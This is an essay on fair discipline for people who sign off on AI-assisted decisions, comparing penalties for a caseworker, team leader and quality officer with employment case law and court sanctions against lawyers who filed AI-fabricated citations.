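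Marx's categories could also produce a milder result for the team leader. Someone who sincerely thought the system was too accurate to need checking showed at-risk behaviour and needs coaching. Continuing to approve unopened files after the coaching would be reckless.

On these facts, the caseworker deserves no penalty and the agency should change her target. A formal warning seems right for the team leader, or removal from reviewing if the conduct was a habit. Dismissing the quality officer could be proportionate if the officer has no good explanation.

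### Legal tests

In *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, listed 12 factors for choosing a penalty. They include:

- how serious the offence was, and whether it was intentional
- the employee's job level, disciplinary record and past work
- how clearly the employee knew the rules
- mitigating circumstances, such as unusual tensions at work
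- whether the employee could be rehabilitated, and whether a lighter penalty would be enough.

An employer must also consider the penalties it gave colleagues for similar offences. Under these factors, the quota would help the caseworker, and seniority would count against the team leader. Another factor is the publicity the offence attracted, so a reviewer whose mistake happened to reach the newspapers could receive a harsher penalty.

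British law gives employers more discretion. Under section 98(4) of the Employment Rights Act 1996, the fairness of a dismissal depends on whether the employer acted reasonably in treating its reason as sufficient, taking into account its size and administrative resources. Employment tribunals ask whether the dismissal fell within a "band of reasonable responses". Even if its members would have given a warning, a tribunal must find the dismissal fair if a reasonable employer could have dismissed the employee. A dismissal can therefore be legally fair but harsher than the employee deserved.

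The employer's investigation has to be reasonable too. If the agency dismissed the caseworker without asking how much time she had, it could lose on that point alone.

The agency might cite *Alidair v Taylor* (1978), which concerned a pilot dismissed after a bad landing. Lord Denning ruled that in some jobs the slightest departure from a high standard is so dangerous that one failure can justify dismissal. Reason calls this a "hang them all" judgement, since every pilot makes a mistake eventually. The ruling would also be a poor defence for the agency, which can hardly claim to require near-perfection when it let its reviewers carry on after its own tests showed that they missed 30% of planted errors.

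Lawyers have begun to apply the usual principles to AI. In Canadian HR Reporter's *It was the AI, not me* (2026), the employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe advises employers to treat AI like any other work tool. She considers discipline appropriate if an employee copies a fabricated answer into client work without reviewing it and the mistake causes serious damage. She distinguishes this from a mistake by an employee who was trained, followed the policy, used judgement and double-checked. Lapointe advises against fixed penalties for particular errors and says employers should first investigate and hear the employee's side.

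Her advice would protect a reviewer who made an honest mistake. It doesn't quite fit the caseworker, who had no time to double-check anything. An employee who chooses to paste in an AI system's answer usually decides how long to spend checking it, but the agency made that decision for the caseworker.

### Do strict penalties keep reviewers alert?

The agency could argue that dismissing the caseworker will make other reviewers more careful. Experiments offer some support. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-related errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task.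 Students with a 60% reliable decision aid made more errors than those with an 80% reliable one, but there was no such difference among students who were held accountable.

The results for professionals are less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the result doesn't show that an employer can produce the same attitude with threats.

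The experiments are evidence for making reviewers explain their decisions. None of the participants risked losing a job, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether dismissal works better than a conversation.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), a research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, concludes that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people know about it before they form an opinion. People who have to justify a decision they have already made tend to defend it. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is interested in how people decided rather than in a particular outcome. The audience's views should be unknown, because people tend to adopt views they expect their audience to like.

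Dismissing a reviewer because an approval turned out badly holds them accountable for the outcome, while asking reviewers each week to explain how they checked a few randomly chosen files would hold them accountable for their process. Lerner and Tetlock's findings support the weekly questions, provided the person asking doesn't obviously want quick approvals. Accountability for outcomes can work better in other settings. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, those held accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable for process. But unlike forecasters, reviewers often never find out whether they were right.

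### Concealed errors and defensive refusals

A caseworker who realises an hour later that she approved a wrong decision can report it before the claimant misses a payment. If she could lose her job by reporting it, she may keep quiet.

According to Dekker, a former air-safety researcher at Lund University, threats of prosecution stop people from reporting errors but not from making them. He cites a 50% fall in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. In New Zealand, after prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording from a 1995 crash that killed four people, other pilots began switching off their recorders.

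Reason describes the opposite policy at British Airways. The airline promised not to discipline staff for reported incidents, except in rare cases where no reasonably prudent employee would have acted as they did. Safety reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while reports in the most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. The policy may not have caused all of this, since the airline also improved how it analysed and responded to reports.

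Reason quotes a more precise rule for American pilots. The aviation regulator waived the penalty for a violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The violation had to be inadvertent and involve no crime or accident, and the pilot needed a clean record for the previous five years. An agency could offer reviewers a similar waiver, which would protect a caseworker who reported a miss but not a quality officer who approved a known fault.

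Strict penalties can also make reviewers refuse good recommendations. Suppose a carefully checked file still has a 1.6% chance of being wrong, one wrong approval in ten comes to light, and dismissal would cost the reviewer the equivalent of 1,700 hours' work. The expected cost of approving the file is

0.016 × 0.1 × 1,700 = 2.7 hours

If refusing means only half an hour of paperwork, a reviewer who considers only her own interests will refuse every file. Refusing protects the claimant when the system recommends stopping a benefit, but when it recommends granting one, somebody who needs the money has to wait.

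*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) warns that people who work with a system much more capable than they are may interfere more than necessary, and that managers may blame them for bad outcomes even when trusting the system was right. Fear can also lead reviewers to approve more. Canadian HR Reporter describes an IBM survey in which 41% of human resources chiefs thought that many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI. A reviewer who could be punished for refusing as well as for approving has little reason to think about the file.

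Punishment is still sometimes justified. Reason points out that staff usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and lose faith in a disciplinary system that ignores them. But he also says that delayed punishment generally doesn't improve behaviour and can cause resentment, including among people who only fear being next. Frequent checks of how reviewers work are therefore likely to achieve more than an occasional dismissal. The agency can reserve dismissal for conduct like the quality officer's.

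### Who draws the line

Dekker objects to the idea that an organisation only needs to draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In his view, an act becomes culpable only through how people choose to describe it. Reason's questions therefore don't settle whether someone is culpable, because somebody still has to decide what the person intended, whether a procedure was workable, and what counts as a deficiency in training. Dekker thinks it matters more who makes those decisions than where the line is.

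Dekker's argument goes too far if it means that the quality officer's approval and the caseworker's differ only in how we describe them. The officer knew about the mismatch and the caseworker didn't, no matter who is judging. But Dekker is right about the many cases that depend on judgement. If the manager who set the target of 180 files decides whether two minutes was enough time, the decision will probably go against the caseworker.

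Dekker recommends that a safety department outside the normal chain of command deal with incidents, and that people who do the same job help judge them. He also wants organisations to abolish penalties such as suspension after an incident. That would suit the caseworker, but an agency may have a good reason to stop the quality officer from approving more files while it investigates.

European aviation law addresses part of his concern. Under the 2014 regulation, each organisation must consult staff representatives before adopting its just culture rules, and each country must name a body that staff can report breaches to. *Just Culture Body*, from Luxembourg's Directorate of Civil Aviation, describes one such body. An outside body could also help reviewers, because it has no stake in defending the agency's targets.

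### How Australia graded the Robodebt officials

After a royal commission reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023, the Australian Public Service Commission investigated 16 people. According to its *Executive summary*, the investigation concerned public servants involved in designing, delivering and monitoring the scheme. It therefore extended well beyond the staff who processed the debt notices.

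According to ACOSS, an Australian welfare organisation, the inquiry found that 12 of the 16 had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Two former agency heads committed 25 of the breaches. Information Age's *Failure of government* reports that the inquiry rated the other ten people's 72 breaches from "moderate to very serious". Some officials had misled ministers or senior colleagues about whether the scheme was lawful or accurate. Others had set timeframes without considering staff capacity or the quality of the work, much like the manager who set the target of 180 files.

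SBS reports that the inquiry didn't hold any one person wholly to blame and described a chain of individual failures. The inquiry still made separate findings about each person.

The sanctions depended heavily on who still worked for the government. Only four of the 12 did, and their penalties included reprimands, fines, demotions and a pay cut. The government had no power to sanction the others. The two former agency heads averaged 12.5 breaches each, compared with 7.2 for the other ten, but received no sanction, though ACOSS says they must disclose the findings if they apply for government work. The number of breaches is only a rough measure of fault, because an investigator can count the same course of conduct as one breach or several.

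In February 2025, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that it would investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it. That investigation concerns corruption and is separate from workplace discipline.

None of the reported sanctions was a dismissal, though some of the breaches were serious and the scheme wrongly pursued a very large number of people for debts. The four officials may have been punished too lightly. But if a demotion or a fine can be enough for an official who breached the code, it is hard to see how dismissal could be proportionate for a caseworker who missed one error in a two-minute review.

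## When disciplining only one reviewer is unfair

Even if the caseworker deserved some penalty, she has another complaint. The team leader and the quality officer approved the same decision and kept their jobs. A reviewer in her position might argue:

1. Employers should treat like cases alike.
2. My colleagues approved the same decision as I did.
3. My employer didn't punish them.
4. So my employer shouldn't punish me.

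Few people would reject the first premise, but it applies only to cases that are alike in the ways that matter. The second premise doesn't show that these cases are alike, because the three reviewers knew different things and made very different efforts. The third may be false, since a colleague who is still at work may have received a warning or be awaiting a hearing. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the employer could also treat the reviewers alike by dismissing them all.

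The caseworker has a better argument, which is that her colleagues behaved worse than she did but she received the harsher penalty. This argument relies only on the principle that a worse fault shouldn't bring a lighter penalty without a good reason, so it holds even if the three cases aren't alike.

A disciplined reviewer can make two different complaints: that she did nothing wrong, or that she was treated worse than others who did the same. If the caseworker made a blameless error, her dismissal is unfair even if her colleagues are dismissed too. The team leader, who approved a file without opening it, could make only the second complaint. If the agency had dismissed the team leader and kept the quality officer, the team leader would have had to admit fault and argue that the officer's was at least as bad.

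### The safety form at Thames Water

An employee who did something wrong can still win a complaint of unequal treatment, as a coordinator at the British company Thames Water did in the Court of Appeal case *Newbound v Thames Water Utilities Ltd* (2015). In July 2011 he twice entered a London sewer wearing a dust mask instead of breathing apparatus. Earlier that day he had signed a safety form that required the apparatus. His manager had read the requirement aloud, but the coordinator was in a hurry and only skimmed the form.

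A less experienced colleague was in charge of safety at the sewer. He had countersigned a permit that also required breathing apparatus. He checked the gas readings and twice let the coordinator and a contractor go in without the apparatus. For the first entry, he also failed to bring the winch needed to lift out an injured person.

Thames Water dismissed the coordinator, who had 34 years' service and a clean disciplinary record, and gave the colleague a written warning. The manager who wrote the first report thought both men might be guilty of gross misconduct. A more senior manager then reduced the charge against the colleague because he was inexperienced and seemed sorry. This meant the colleague could no longer be dismissed, whatever his hearing found.

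An employment tribunal held that no reasonable employer would have dismissed the coordinator. Nobody had trained him in the new form, and managers had long let him decide whether he needed the apparatus. The tribunal also held, as a separate ground, that the difference in treatment was unfair. The Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned the decision, and the Court of Appeal restored it. Lord Justice Bean wrote that he had "rarely seen such an obvious case of unjustified disparity".

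The tribunal still found the coordinator 40% at fault for his dismissal and reduced his compensation accordingly. He resembles the team leader more than the caseworker, since he signed for something he hadn't properly read. If the coordinator could show that his employer had singled him out unfairly, the caseworker ought to have an easier time doing so.

Thames Water also held it against him that he had shown no remorse. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because he had admitted from the start that he wore no breathing apparatus and was only explaining why. In *Paul v East Surrey District Health Authority* (1995), however, the same court had allowed employers to be more lenient with someone who admits misconduct and accepts help than with someone who refuses responsibility or falsely accuses colleagues of conspiring.

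This creates a trap for a reviewer who has both complaints. If the team leader apologises at once and the caseworker insists that two minutes wasn't enough, a manager may think the team leader has learned a lesson and the caseworker is being argumentative. An apology is some evidence about future conduct, but an innocent person has less to apologise for. A manager who rewards apologies before establishing who was at fault may punish an innocent reviewer more harshly than a guilty one.

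### Who counts as a comparator

A comparator is a colleague whose conduct and treatment an employer or court compares with those of the disciplined person. The main question is how similar the two must be.

British tribunals start from *Hadjioannou v Coral Casinos Ltd* (1981), in which an employee pointed to how his employer had dealt with a similar offence on another occasion. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the treatment of other employees can matter in three ways:

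- The employer led staff to believe that it would overlook such conduct, or at least not dismiss anyone for it.
- The treatment of others suggests that the employer's stated reason for the dismissal isn't the real one.
- The employer was more lenient in "truly parallel circumstances", which suggests that dismissal was unreasonable.

It also warned that few cases would be similar enough. The Court of Appeal approved this approach in *Paul*. According to XpertHR's *Misconduct*, the court held that the tribunal had been wrong to find a dismissal unfair for inconsistency. The factors to compare include the nature and degree of the misconduct, any mitigating circumstances and each employee's attitude, according to theHRDIRECTOR. In the Thames Water case, the Court of Appeal cited both decisions without questioning either.

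The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Hillcrest Care Ltd v. Morrison* (2004) shows how much a small difference between two employees' conduct can matter. An employer concluded that an off-duty social worker at a children's home had watched an on-duty colleague smoke cannabis in his car. The social worker never reported it and was dismissed. Another social worker thought the colleague looked drugged when he came back inside, but didn't report it until the next morning. He received an informal reprimand. A tribunal found the dismissal unfair in comparison with the reprimand. The appeal tribunal sent the case back because the first tribunal hadn't asked whether the two men's circumstances were truly parallel, given that one had reported the incident late and the other not at all.

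The Thames Water case suggests that the agency couldn't defend the caseworker's dismissal by proving that the colleagues it spared were guiltier. The colleague in that case had a different role with more responsibility, and this made the coordinator's complaint stronger. A strict reading of the "truly parallel" test would hurt the caseworker, because her colleagues behaved worse and so their circumstances weren't parallel to hers, but it would be absurd if their greater guilt helped the agency.

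The contractor who entered the sewer with the coordinator didn't count as a comparator, because Thames Water didn't employ him. The company told his employer that it no longer wanted him working in its trunk sewers. Excluding him as a comparator makes sense, because a company can't formally discipline another firm's staff. But it will be harder to hold an agency to equal treatment if it hires some of its reviewers through an outside firm.

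In the United States, the Merit Systems Protection Board made such complaints harder for federal employees in *Singh v. U.S. Postal Service* (2022). The Postal Service had demoted a transport manager in Los Angeles for misusing his position and for improper conduct. He sought nationwide records of how it had treated similar misconduct. The Board held that records covering California and Hawaii over two years were enough, and it overruled its decisions since 2010 that had been more generous to employees.

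Under *Singh*, a comparator must have committed the same or a similar offence. The Board won't compare the seriousness of different offences. For example, it rejected its earlier approach to the case of a supervisor who drove a government car to a restaurant, drank there and lied about it. The Board had reduced his dismissal to a 45-day suspension, partly because others who misused government cars had received lighter penalties, though none of them had lied.

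The Merit Systems Protection Board has since applied *Singh* to an employee of a drug-testing laboratory who was removed from his post for errors in handling and labelling samples. He compared himself with staff in another department who had taken labels off forms or bottles. The Board decided that none of them had committed the same or a similar offence.

Whether reviewers committed the same offence can depend heavily on how the benefits agency words the charge. If it charges all three with approving a wrong decision, they have committed the same offence. If it charges the caseworker with missing an error and the quality officer with ignoring one, it can argue that the offences were different. An investigator should therefore compare what the reviewers did before anyone drafts the charges.

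People who took part in the same incident are easier to compare, even if they work in different departments. In *Williams v. Social Security Administration* (2009), an employee who had taken part in a tax fraud scheme alleged that the agency had treated the scheme's organiser more leniently by re-employing him, which the agency disputed. A federal appeals court held that their separate chains of command didn't by themselves justify treating them differently, and sent the case back for more evidence. The caseworker could use the same reasoning to compare herself with a quality officer in another department, and perhaps with the manager who set the target.

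Under *Singh*, it also matters whether the employer "knowingly and unjustifiably" treated people differently. Requiring knowledge protects an employer that honestly didn't know about a similar case in another office. But it could also reward an agency for not looking. If the agency examined only the caseworker's log, it might say it never knew the team leader hadn't opened the file. That shouldn't excuse the agency when the three approvals are in the same record and the caseworker has pointed to them.

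Most private employees in the United States have no general right to a fair reason for dismissal. Union members often do, because their contracts require "just cause". In the 1960s, the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out seven tests of just cause, one of which is whether the employer has applied its rules and penalties even-handedly. He thought an employer that failed any one test normally lacked just cause, though other arbitrators needn't follow him. An employer that had been lax could still become strict, provided it told everyone beforehand. The Court of Appeal similarly said in *Paul* that changing an established policy without warning would be unfair.

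South African lawyers call equal treatment in discipline the parity principle. The country's old dismissal code asked employers to be consistent with their past practice and between employees who took part in the same misconduct. Consistency remains relevant to whether a dismissal is fair under the Code of Good Practice that replaced it in September 2025. But in *SACCAWU v Irvin & Johnson* (1999), the Labour Appeal Court treated consistency as one element of fairness rather than a separate rule, and saw no reason why other employees should benefit from a manager's honest mistake. The principle also compares employees with other employees, so the officials suspended over fabricated references would gain little by pointing to the ministers who approved the document.

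### Differences that justify different penalties

Once an employer has identified the right comparators, it has to decide whether any difference between them justifies the difference in their penalties.

| Difference | When it supports a lighter penalty | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The person had less responsibility for catching the error | The quality officer's job was to catch what others had missed |
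| Knowledge | The person didn't know of the fault and had no easy way to find out | Only the quality officer noticed the mismatch |
| Effort | The person tried to check | The caseworker tried, and the team leader didn't |
| Record | The person had no earlier misconduct | Unknown |
| Candour | The person reported the error or admitted it promptly | Unknown |
| Power to stop the decision | A refusal would have achieved little | The same for all three |

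Every known difference between the caseworker and the team leader either favours the caseworker or is irrelevant. To justify disciplining only her, the agency would need to find something in her record or her candour, and even that might not be enough. A bad record can justify a heavier penalty for a fault, but it can't turn a blameless error into a fault. Suppose she already had a final warning for approving unopened files. If she had done it again, the agency could have punished her more severely than a team leader with a clean record. But this time she opened the file and missed an error that a competent colleague could easily have missed, so the warning wouldn't justify punishing her.

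Some differences between reviewers can count either for or against the one being disciplined. Thames Water thought the coordinator's 34 years of experience made his conduct worse, since he should have known better. The tribunal thought his long, clean record deserved more weight in his favour. Both could be right, because experience makes it harder to plead ignorance, while a long record without misconduct suggests that dismissal isn't needed to prevent another incident. An employer that considers only the first point has prejudged the case.

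The size of the difference matters too. Penalties come in a few large steps, so one person may get a warning and another be dismissed for nearly equal faults. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Beedell v. West Ferry Printers Ltd* (2000) describes such a case, *Securicor v Smith* (1989). Two guards broke the same cash-handling rule and put two containers of cash at risk. Their employer dismissed both, then decided on appeal that one was less culpable and reinstated him with a final warning. A tribunal saw practically no distinction between them and found the other guard's dismissal unfair. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding because the tribunal had substituted its own view for the employer's.

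British employers therefore have some discretion over how they compare people and how severely they penalize them. This can leave someone with a real grievance but without a valid legal claim. In Personnel Today's *Kay v Cheadle Royal Healthcare Ltd t/a Affinity Healthcare*, a hospital dismissed a deputy ward nurse for bullying a doctor. The investigation found that a staff nurse was heavily implicated too, but the hospital took no action against her. The tribunal still found the dismissal fair, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld its decision, according to *Kay v Cheadle Royal Healthcare Ltd (T/A Affinity Healthcare)*.

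Breaking a safety rule, as the Thames Water coordinator did, doesn't guarantee the same result either. Employment Cases Update's *General Mills (Berwick) Ltd v Glowacki* describes an employee who disabled a machine's sensors and climbed inside to repair it. He persuaded a tribunal that his employer had unfairly treated a colleague better, but lost on appeal.

### Does a colleague's luck give anyone a right?

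The main objection to the singled-out reviewer's argument is that treating one person leniently doesn't entitle anyone else to leniency. If the quality officer deserves dismissal, that remains true even though the agency was too lenient with the team leader.

In *MBNA v Jones* (2015), a bank's employee punched a colleague in the face at a party for the bank's 20th anniversary. According to theHRDIRECTOR, the colleague had kneed him earlier and sent him threatening texts afterwards. Personnel Today reports that the bank found both men guilty of gross misconduct, but dismissed the one who threw the punch and gave the other a final written warning. The employment tribunal found the dismissal unfair only because of this difference in treatment, according to the Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment, *MBNA Ltd v Jones*. The appeal tribunal disagreed, holding that if dismissing one employee is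 reasonable, undue leniency to another is "neither here nor there" (quoted in Employment Law Worldview's *Dismissed employee in party fail cannot rely on leniency shown to colleague*).

The US Merit Systems Protection Board gives a practical reason for the same view. In *Singh*, it pointed out that an earlier penalty may itself have been unreasonable, so a strict rule of consistency could force a manager to be lenient about serious misconduct because another manager once was. Its guidance adds that an agency may present evidence that an earlier penalty was too lenient. The employer may also have had no choice about a colleague's lighter penalty. *Penalties Mitigated in Arbitration, after an Agency Decision* (Sgarlat) gives the rule that an arbitrator's later reduction of colleagues' penalties doesn't prove the agency treated anyone unequally.

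Philosophers have had a similar argument about the death penalty. Ernest van den Haag argued in *The Ultimate Punishment* (1986) that guilt is personal, so a murderer who deserves execution still deserves it if other murderers escape. Stephen Nathanson had taken the opposite side in *Does It Matter If the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* (1985), arguing that what a person deserves doesn't settle whether an authority acts justly in imposing it. An official who punishes some guilty people and spares others for irrelevant reasons can treat those punished unjustly.

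Van den Haag's point is convincing when different managers decided separate cases years apart, because nobody should have to repeat an old mistake. It is much weaker when one manager has all three files, knows what each person did, and punishes only one. That manager chose to be lenient with the other two. If the manager can't explain the difference, they may be hiding the real reason.

### What selective punishment can hide

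Disciplining only one reviewer is unfair when the employer singles out that reviewer because of race. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976), two white employees alleged that their employer had dismissed them for stealing antifreeze from a shipment but kept a Black colleague accused of the same theft. The US Supreme Court held that the federal laws against racial discrimination protect white employees too. An employer may dismiss employees for theft, but it must apply that policy to people of every race. The Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof.

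At that stage, the employees in *McDonald* only had to allege that the employer had kept someone involved in misconduct of comparable seriousness. They didn't have to show that everyone was exactly equally culpable. This comparison is looser than *Singh* allows, but it suits a discrimination case because the court is asking a different question, about the employer's motive, and even an imperfect comparator can be evidence of that.

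A similar argument appears in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Ms Neelam Lal v Driving Vehicle Standards Agency* (2025). The agency had dismissed Lal, partly over a suspected data breach. She argued that the first tribunal should have considered how the agency treated colleagues in similar circumstances, as evidence of race and disability discrimination. In Britain, employees can claim discrimination even if they are too new to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, which currently requires two years' service and will require six months from January 2027.

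The reason may instead be retaliation. Suppose the caseworker had complained about the target a month before the wrong decision. The agency might then be using the error as an excuse to dismiss a critic. How it treated her colleagues would matter even if she had been careless, because it would suggest that the agency doesn't normally dismiss people for careless approvals. This is the second of the three uses of comparators in *Hadjioannou*.

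Employers may also protect senior staff. One case rarely proves it, since a junior employee is sometimes the only person at fault, but a pattern can. Suppose an agency has had five wrong approvals, each by a caseworker, a team leader and a quality officer, and every time it dismissed only the caseworker. If each of the three had been equally likely to deserve dismissal, the chance of this happening would be

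(1/3)⁵ = 0.4%

Caseworkers may have been at fault more often, for example because they are less experienced. If so, the agency should be able to show this from the five files.

The choice of investigator matters for the same reason. At Thames Water, two managers were at the sewer during the first entry, and one of them noticed the coordinator come out without breathing apparatus. That manager wrote the first report. The other reduced the charge against the colleague, ran the disciplinary investigation and presented the case against the coordinator. Both may have acted in good faith, but someone who hadn't been there would have been in a better position to ask what everyone at the sewer should have done.

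### Punishing everyone

Giving reviewers the same penalty when their conduct differed is just as unfair as disciplining only one of several who acted the same way. An employer could avoid accusations of favouritism by penalising everyone equally, but in the benefit case this would treat the caseworker's honest effort like knowingly approving a faulty file.

Equal penalties are fair when the faults are equal. In *Beedell*, a printing company dismissed two employees for fighting because it concluded that both had been violent. One of them argued that he should only have been warned, because his opponent had started the fight and, after a fight in 1991, the company had dismissed the aggressor but only warned the other man. The tribunal rejected his claim of unfair dismissal. The company had reached different conclusions about who was violent in the two fights, so it was not inconsistent to impose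 different penalties.

Punishing a whole group because nobody can tell which member was responsible is harder to justify. In *Monie v Coral Racing* (1981), money disappeared from a betting company's safe, which only an area manager and his assistant could have opened. The company couldn't work out which of them was responsible, so it dismissed both. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that this was fair.

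XpertHR reports that *Parr v Whitbread* (1990) extended this approach to a larger group, provided the employer meets certain criteria. About £4,600 had gone missing from an off-licence where four employees had the same opportunity to take it. The employer must show that:

- somebody did something that would justify dismissing an individual
- it investigated properly
- it reasonably believed that more than one person could have done it
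- it reasonably identified everyone who could have done it
- it couldn't reasonably identify which of them did.

If there was only one thief, dismissing all four means dismissing three innocent people. Each of the four is only 25% likely to be guilty, well short of "more likely than not". The employer has a real interest in getting rid of a thief, but dismissal for theft does real damage to an innocent person, who has to explain it to the next employer. Moving all four to work that doesn't involve cash would protect the money with much less harm to the innocent.

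The appeal tribunal also allows an employer to dismiss only some of the suspects. Brightmine's *Frames Snooker Centre v Boyce* (1992) explains that the employer needs "solid and sensible grounds" for the distinction, which don't have to relate to the offence. That seems right if, say, one suspect has handled large sums honestly for 20 years. But grounds unrelated to the offence leave room for favouritism, and a manager's friendship with one suspect shouldn't count.

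These cases will rarely apply to human reviewers, because an approval log normally shows who approved what. They could apply if three reviewers shared a login and one of them approved a faulty file. The agency might then meet all five criteria in *Parr* and still be wrong to dismiss anyone, because it created the uncertainty by letting them share the login. It should instead give each reviewer a separate account.

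### Raising or lowering the penalties

When an employer finds that it has penalized one reviewer more harshly than others, it can raise the others' penalties, lower that reviewer's, or accept the difference. The right choice depends on what caused the difference.

| Why the colleague received less | What the employer should do |
|---|---|
| The colleague was less at fault | Keep both penalties if the gap fits the difference in fault |
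| The colleague was equally at fault, and this penalty is too harsh | Lower this penalty |
| The colleague was equally at fault, and this penalty is deserved | Correct the colleague's penalty if that is still fair, and otherwise accept the difference and announce the standard for next time |
| The employer was discriminating, retaliating or protecting someone | Withdraw the penalty and have somebody independent decide every case again |

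Raising a colleague's penalty only for the sake of equality helps nobody. If the agency dismissed the quality officer to make the caseworker's dismissal look fair, the officer would lose a job and the caseworker wouldn't get hers back. The officer's own conduct may still justify punishment. The agency also shouldn't reopen a colleague's case merely because somebody complained about unequal treatment. Staff would soon learn that such complaints get other people punished, and would stop making them.

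A tribunal has fewer options than an employer because it can't punish colleagues who aren't part of the case. It can only help the claimant, and that help often comes late. The coordinator at Thames Water was awarded £54,197.84, but the Court of Appeal didn't settle his claim until nearly four years after his dismissal. An internal appeal that examines all the approvals together could correct the same mistake within weeks.

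In the benefit case, the agency should reinstate the caseworker with back pay, because she deserves no penalty, whatever happens to the others. It should separately ask the team leader and the quality officer to explain their approvals, and ask the manager to explain the target. If it has already told any of them that it will take no action, it should reopen that person's case only for a serious reason, such as a log it hadn't examined. Evidence that the quality officer saw the mismatch and approved anyway would be serious enough.

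## How courts have divided sanctions among lawyers who signed AI-written filings

American judges have to give reasons when they sanction (formally penalise) lawyers, whereas employers rarely publish their reasons for punishing one approver and sparing another. Since 2023, judges have often sanctioned lawyers for filing documents that cite court decisions invented by an AI system. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2026) mentions a researcher's count of 509 cases involving such inventions by November 2025. In some, several lawyers had put their names to the same document, so the judge had to decide what each of them deserved.

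### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most documents that lawyers file in federal civil cases. A lawyer who signs or files one certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the signer has this duty personally and can't delegate it. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), it added that a signature certifies that the signer has read the document. Rule 11 therefore defines what a lawyer's approval means, which many organisations never do for their reviewers.

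The test is whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, so a sincere belief that a fake case is real is no defence. But federal appeals courts disagree about what a judge must find when the judge, rather than the other side, raises the problem. According to the Kansas order, the appeals court covering New York requires bad faith if the lawyer can no longer correct or withdraw the document. The Kansas court does not, so a lawyer who honestly trusted a colleague could be fined in Kansas but not in New York.

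Rule 11 also limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position, so fines measure blame imperfectly. Judges do, however, consider how much each lawyer was at fault.

### The lawyer who used AI and the lawyers who trusted them

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents. That lawyer wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court in Manhattan, so a colleague signed the filing, but he didn't check the cases. The judge imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

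The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) points out that the lawyers in *Mata* took nearly three months to admit that AI had produced the fake opinions and misled the judge in the meantime. The penalty was therefore partly for their later conduct, and because the lawyers shared it, it doesn't show which of them the judge blamed more for the original filing.

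In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, the Wyoming court did distinguish among the lawyers. A lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, a large national firm, uploaded a draft to the firm's own AI tool and told it to "add more case law". Eight of the nine cases cited in the document he filed didn't exist. The document also carried the signatures of his supervisor and a local lawyer who had sponsored their admission to the case, neither of whom had seen it before he filed it.

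Judge Kelly Rankin fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two lawyers $1,000 each. He found it understandable that the supervisor had relied on an experienced colleague, but held that this didn't excuse making no inquiry at all. If either of those two had looked at the document, they might have noticed that the fake citations lacked page references and full dates. Looking up the cases would have been more reliable. Only one of the nine was real, so anyone who looked up two would have found at least one fake.

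Rankin added that it might have been a closer call if the supervisor and the local lawyer had made some inquiry. He distinguished an incomplete check from no check at all. The same distinction matters when comparing a caseworker who reads a file quickly with a team leader who never opens it.

Other judges have also sanctioned the drafter most heavily. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), an Oklahoma case that the Kansas order cites, the drafter had to pay $3,000, a lawyer on the case who didn't sign $2,000, and a lawyer who signed without reviewing the document $1,000. The amount a lawyer pays doesn't depend only on whether they signed.

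In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania gave two lawyers different sanctions for submitting at least eight invented citations. One must pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). The other must share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers.

### Equal sanctions in Alabama

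The *Sanctions Order* (2025) in *Johnson v. Dunn*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, treated the lawyer who used AI no more severely than two colleagues who didn't know about it. All three worked for Butler Snow, a law firm defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of them drafted two motions and sent them to the other two, both partners who supervised him. One partner added citations from ChatGPT, five of which were false. The drafter corrected grammar and typos, then signed and filed the motions without checking the new citations. The other partner, who led the group, hadn't read the first motion and had only skimmed the second.

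Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license lawyers. She also made them send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every other case they were working on. Rule 11 didn't apply because these were motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. She relied instead on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. In her view, the two lawyers who didn't know about ChatGPT met that standard because they had made no effort to ensure that the motions were true.

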